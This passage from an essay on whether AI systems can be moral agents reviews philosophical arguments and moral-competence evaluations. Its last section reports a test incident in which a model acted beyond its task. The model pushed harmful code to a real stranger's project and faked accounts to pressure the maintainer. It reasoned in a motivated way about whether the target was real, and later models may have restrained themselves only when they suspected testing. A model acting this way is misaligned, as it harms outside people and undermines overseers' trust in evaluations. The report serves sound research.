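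Semler also requires moral understanding, which takes more than following rules. Drawing on the philosopher Alison Hills, Semler says it includes the ability to explain in one's own words why an act is wrong and to reach the right conclusion about similar cases. A hospital robot with this ability could explain why a fasting patient shouldn't have water and conclude, without another rule, that the patient shouldn't have orange juice either.

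A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can still learn that breaking someone's arm hurts, and nobody would excuse them for doing it. This counts against the second premise if the premise requires an agent to have felt the same kind of suffering it inflicts. Véliz could reply that these people have felt grief or fear and can work out from those what pain must be like, while a machine that had never felt anything would have no experience to reason from.

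The disagreement partly follows the division between theory and simulation. Semler's machine understands pain as theory-theorists think people do, by knowing what causes it and what it leads to. Véliz's requirement makes more sense if understanding someone's pain means recreating it. But even if the machine's understanding were good enough, Véliz could still appeal to the third premise. In Véliz's view, a machine's values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show their weight. Semler can answer that a consideration matters to an agent if it reliably guides what the agent does, but Véliz denies this. Even if a machine could be a moral agent without feelings, it wouldn't follow that any existing machine is one.

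Both sides allow that a moral agent may need mindreading. Semler's outside concept of pain includes the fact that people in pain want it to stop, so a machine that applied this concept to a patient would attribute a feeling and a desire to him. If Semler is right, a moral agent may not need to have feelings, but that is no reason to think it can do without understanding those who have them.

### Morality without mental states

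In 2004 the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued for what they called "mind-less morality", which does not require a moral agent to have mental states. As Formosa and colleagues describe their view, an agent needs only to interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction, and change its behaviour through experience. A machine that adjusts patients' medicine according to their blood tests, and improves with practice, might meet all three conditions.

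Floridi and Sanders can call this machine a moral agent because it does good or harm, but they use the term differently from most philosophers. Gogoshin (2021) writes in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that their work began a trend of separating moral agency from moral responsibility. If the machine gives a patient too much medicine, the hospital should correct it or switch it off, but nobody has to resent it. Their view is therefore compatible with all the versions of the claim that concern responsibility. Véliz argues that acting without human help is not a sign of moral agency, since tornadoes do it too.

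*Do others mind?* (2021) argues more directly for ignoring mental states. Nobody can observe another person's mind, so it seems unreasonable to require a machine to have inner states that we can't check for in one another. The philosopher John Danaher similarly argues that if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we ought to treat it as one.

The argument moves too quickly from what we can observe to what matters. The visitor can't observe whether the nurse took the glass out of care or spite, but the motive still matters. Behaviour is also weaker evidence about a language model than about a person. A model learns from text written by people who have minds, so it would produce sentences that sound like theirs whether or not it had a mind itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares readers who find a mind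 behind such sentences to people who see faces in clouds, but adds that this doesn't make every attribution of a mental state to a machine wrong.

### Owning one's actions

Ward argues that an AI system would have to meet three conditions to be a person: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. Ward includes theory of mind because being a person partly means treating others as persons, which requires recognising that they have minds. Communication also requires theory of mind, on the philosopher Paul Grice's account. When the nurse tells the visitor that the patient is fasting, she intends the visitor to recognise that she intends them to leave the glass alone.

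Personhood is different from moral agency, but one part of Ward's third condition for personhood is close to what Korsgaard requires of a moral agent. Ward thinks a person must be able to examine their own aims and values and change themselves as a result. In early 2025, Ward found mixed evidence that language models had the other abilities and knew of no test for this one. If such reflection is essential, a machine could understand everyone else's reasons and still not be a moral agent because it never questioned its own.

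Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't have reasons of their own in the first place:

1. To be morally responsible, an agent must be able to commit itself to what it does.
2. It can do this only if its thoughts have meaning for the agent itself, and it can regard its actions as its own.
3. The states of a language model have meaning only for the people who interpret them, and the model does not regard its outputs as its own.
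4. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

Keshet illustrates the difference in meaning with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to us. Someone who sees a dog in the yard when there isn't one has made a mistake. Similarly, a person who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it.

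The title refers to how a program picks each next word, often at random, from the probabilities a language model calculates. Keshet is right that a random pick is not a choice. But developers can also make the program always pick the most probable word, and removing the randomness does not settle whether the model chooses.

The third premise therefore needs other support. Keshet points out that models learn to predict words from human text, and says that they don't sample from their own predictions while they learn. This is true of the first stage of training, but developers later train models using the results of the models' own answers. Keshet also allows that thoughts with meaning of their own may have a physical basis. If they do, some physical processes can amount to a commitment, and Keshet needs a reason why processes in a brain can do so but those in a computer can't. The best candidate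 is that a person's words connect with things the person has seen and done, while a model's words connect mainly with other words. That reason would be weaker for a robot that worked on a ward.

### Rules that come from someone else

An older argument concerns where a machine's rules come from. Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, begins with a mousetrap. Nobody praises or blames a mousetrap, because people supplied the rule it follows. Hew generalises this by tracing a system's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied that source's own rules, and so on. There may be several such chains. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those humans are responsible for what it does.

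Adding more machines between a person and the result doesn't remove the person's responsibility. Someone who builds a machine that builds a mousetrap is still responsible for the mousetrap. A system can be responsible for what it does only if it helps to supply its own rules, as Hew thinks sane adults do. He examined the technologies he could foresee, including machine learning and programs that modify themselves, and found that in each the part that makes the changes stays as a human wrote it. Neural networks looked more promising, but he ruled them out if humans train them.

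Some parts of this forecast have held up better than others. Language models are neural networks that humans train, so if the criterion is read literally, they are still not moral agents. But "rules supplied by humans" no longer describes them well. Developers write the training program and choose the text, but nobody writes the rules by which the model answers, and researchers such as Sahin and colleagues need careful experiments to find even a few of them. Progress is more likely to overturn the prediction that the part that makes the changes will stay fixed. A model that can write programs can also work on the program that trains it or its successors. If it rewrote even part of its own training, humans would no longer have supplied all of its rules.

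That would not make such a model a moral agent, because the criterion only rules systems out. A worse problem is that the criterion depends on a system's history instead of what the system can do now. Suppose parents choose all their daughter's genes and plan every detail of her upbringing. She may still grow up to question what they taught her, and if she does, she is as responsible as anyone else, because she can revise her rules, whoever supplied them. Ward's condition of self-reflection concerns this ability, and a machine might or might not meet it, whatever its origins.

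### Blaming a robot

Gogoshin thinks that people ask too much of robots because they have too flattering a picture of how they hold one another responsible. The argument starts from Strawson's idea that responsible agents are those whom it is fitting to praise and blame:

1. An agent is responsible if it has the ability that our practices of praise and blame reflect and encourage.
2. Those practices can't observe or directly change people's reasons, so what they reflect and encourage is behaviour that follows moral rules.
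3. A responsible agent therefore needs only the ability to follow those rules reliably.
4. Some robots could have this ability.
5. So some robots could be responsible.

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend resents it. Gogoshin points out that the man already knew he ought to keep his promise, so the resentment only gives him a non-moral reason to do so, which is that being resented is unpleasant. In this sense people "program" one another to follow rules. Gogoshin accepts that there is a higher kind of moral agency, acting for moral reasons, but denies that praise and blame require it or do much to produce it.

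The second premise is hard to reconcile with how people judge one another. People can infer beliefs only from behaviour, as Gogoshin says, but in Cushman's experiments those beliefs affected blame more than the outcome did. A friend who missed the move because he had mistaken the date would have behaved the same way, but would be blamed much less.

Gogoshin's better argument is that a stricter standard would exclude many people who behave well mainly to win approval. But the accountability version excludes them only if they can't understand a complaint. The man in the bar may keep his next promise just to avoid a quarrel and still know why his friend is upset. A robot that only followed rules would be more like the visitor who answered the nurse's complaint by learning a rule against calling nurses cruel. It might be safe on the ward, but the nurse could not expect it to understand the purpose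 of the rule.

Other philosophers set different standards. Christian List holds that an artificial system could be responsible if it could judge what it ought to do and act on that judgement, get the information it needs, and control which option it takes. Companies can meet these conditions by using ethics committees, and he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't have an equivalent. Daniel Tigard applies Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to machines. On this view, a robot that could give its reasons for moving a glass might be answerable for moving it, even without the regard for others that accountability involves.

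### Right answers for the right reasons

A language model that gives good moral advice may be like Nailer's donor, who gives to charity only to pay less tax. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others (*Nature*, February 2026), distinguishes moral *performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Competence matters in practice because it is better evidence of what a model will do in situations nobody has tested. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, gives the example of a model that decides who should receive an organ transplant.

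The roadmap describes three difficulties in testing for competence:

- The facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without reasoning morally, for example by repeating what it has read about a similar case.
- Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of which are not moral, and their importance varies with the context.
- People in different societies disagree about what is appropriate, and companies release the same model all over the world.

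One recommendation is to use tests designed to expose models' failures as well as tests that confirm what they can do. In the case of the nurse, researchers could change details that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as her name or the colour of the curtains, and then details that should, such as whether the patient has already had his operation. A competent model would change its verdict only in response to the second kind. A model that had merely learned that good nurses withhold water before surgery might still defend her for withholding it afterwards.

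*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral competence into five skills. A model should identify the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh their importance, connect them with moral reasons, combine those reasons into a coherent judgement, and recognise when it needs more information. The last skill is easy to overlook because most test stories include everything the reader needs. The visitor on the ward has only seen a hand take a glass, so the most competent response may be to ask why the person took it.

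Early results differ. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added morally irrelevant noise to situations and asked eight models to list the relevant features. The noise changed how many features the models listed but had little effect on what the lists meant, and the paper draws an optimistic conclusion about the models' competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for competence. The two papers need not conflict, because listing relevant features is only the first of the three things Aleks had to do on his way home. He also had to count the injury as a reason and then take the longer path.

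### A model that attacked a stranger

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access but not the usual safeguards against hacking, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

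The model had described its target as a simulated character who was part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether better information would have stopped the model from attacking. They replayed the episode in a simulation, starting just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. From that point, they either let the model carry on or asked it about the target.

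With about four pieces of evidence in the summary, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Of the seven models compared, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not.

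The results show that a model can recognise a person's interests when asked about them, yet fail to act on them during a task. It had what it needed for the first part of Semler's responsiveness to reasons, but the reason didn't change what it did. The model also used some grasp of other minds against the target, since fake supporters are useful only if they influence what someone thinks. Good mindreading would not have prevented this, just as it does not make psychopaths kind.

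Mythos 5's answers and attacks came from separate runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the model judged an attack harmful and carried it out anyway. It may never have considered whether the attack was harmful. Among the models that attacked, written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. In this respect Mythos 5 resembles Jack, who smashed the car window without thinking. The model's answers suggest that, like him, it could have reached the right verdict. But Jack can also understand the owner's anger and answer for the damage, and the experiment didn't test the model for similar abilities.

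Järviniemi and colleagues suspect Mythos 5 of motivated reasoning. When they asked it whether the target was real, it gave bad arguments more often than the other models did, and every clearly bad argument they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. For example, the model inferred that an AI ran the project because it contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers think training to complete tasks may have caused the bias, but say their evidence is indirect. They also rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reach their decisions, and they studied only hacking tasks.

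The researchers placed eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to find out how common such behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 32%, although it usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The other six models made such attempts in 8% of runs or fewer. Mythos 5's written reasoning for holding back was usually that an attack would be difficult, while several other models' was mostly that it would be harmful or outside the task.

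Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the researchers can't tell whether they are better behaved or just better at recognising a test. McGeer and Pettit's tired nurse also behaves better when she imagines an audience, but the audience reminds her of her patients' fear. If a model holds back only because it suspects a test, its restraint has nothing to do with the person it would have harmed.
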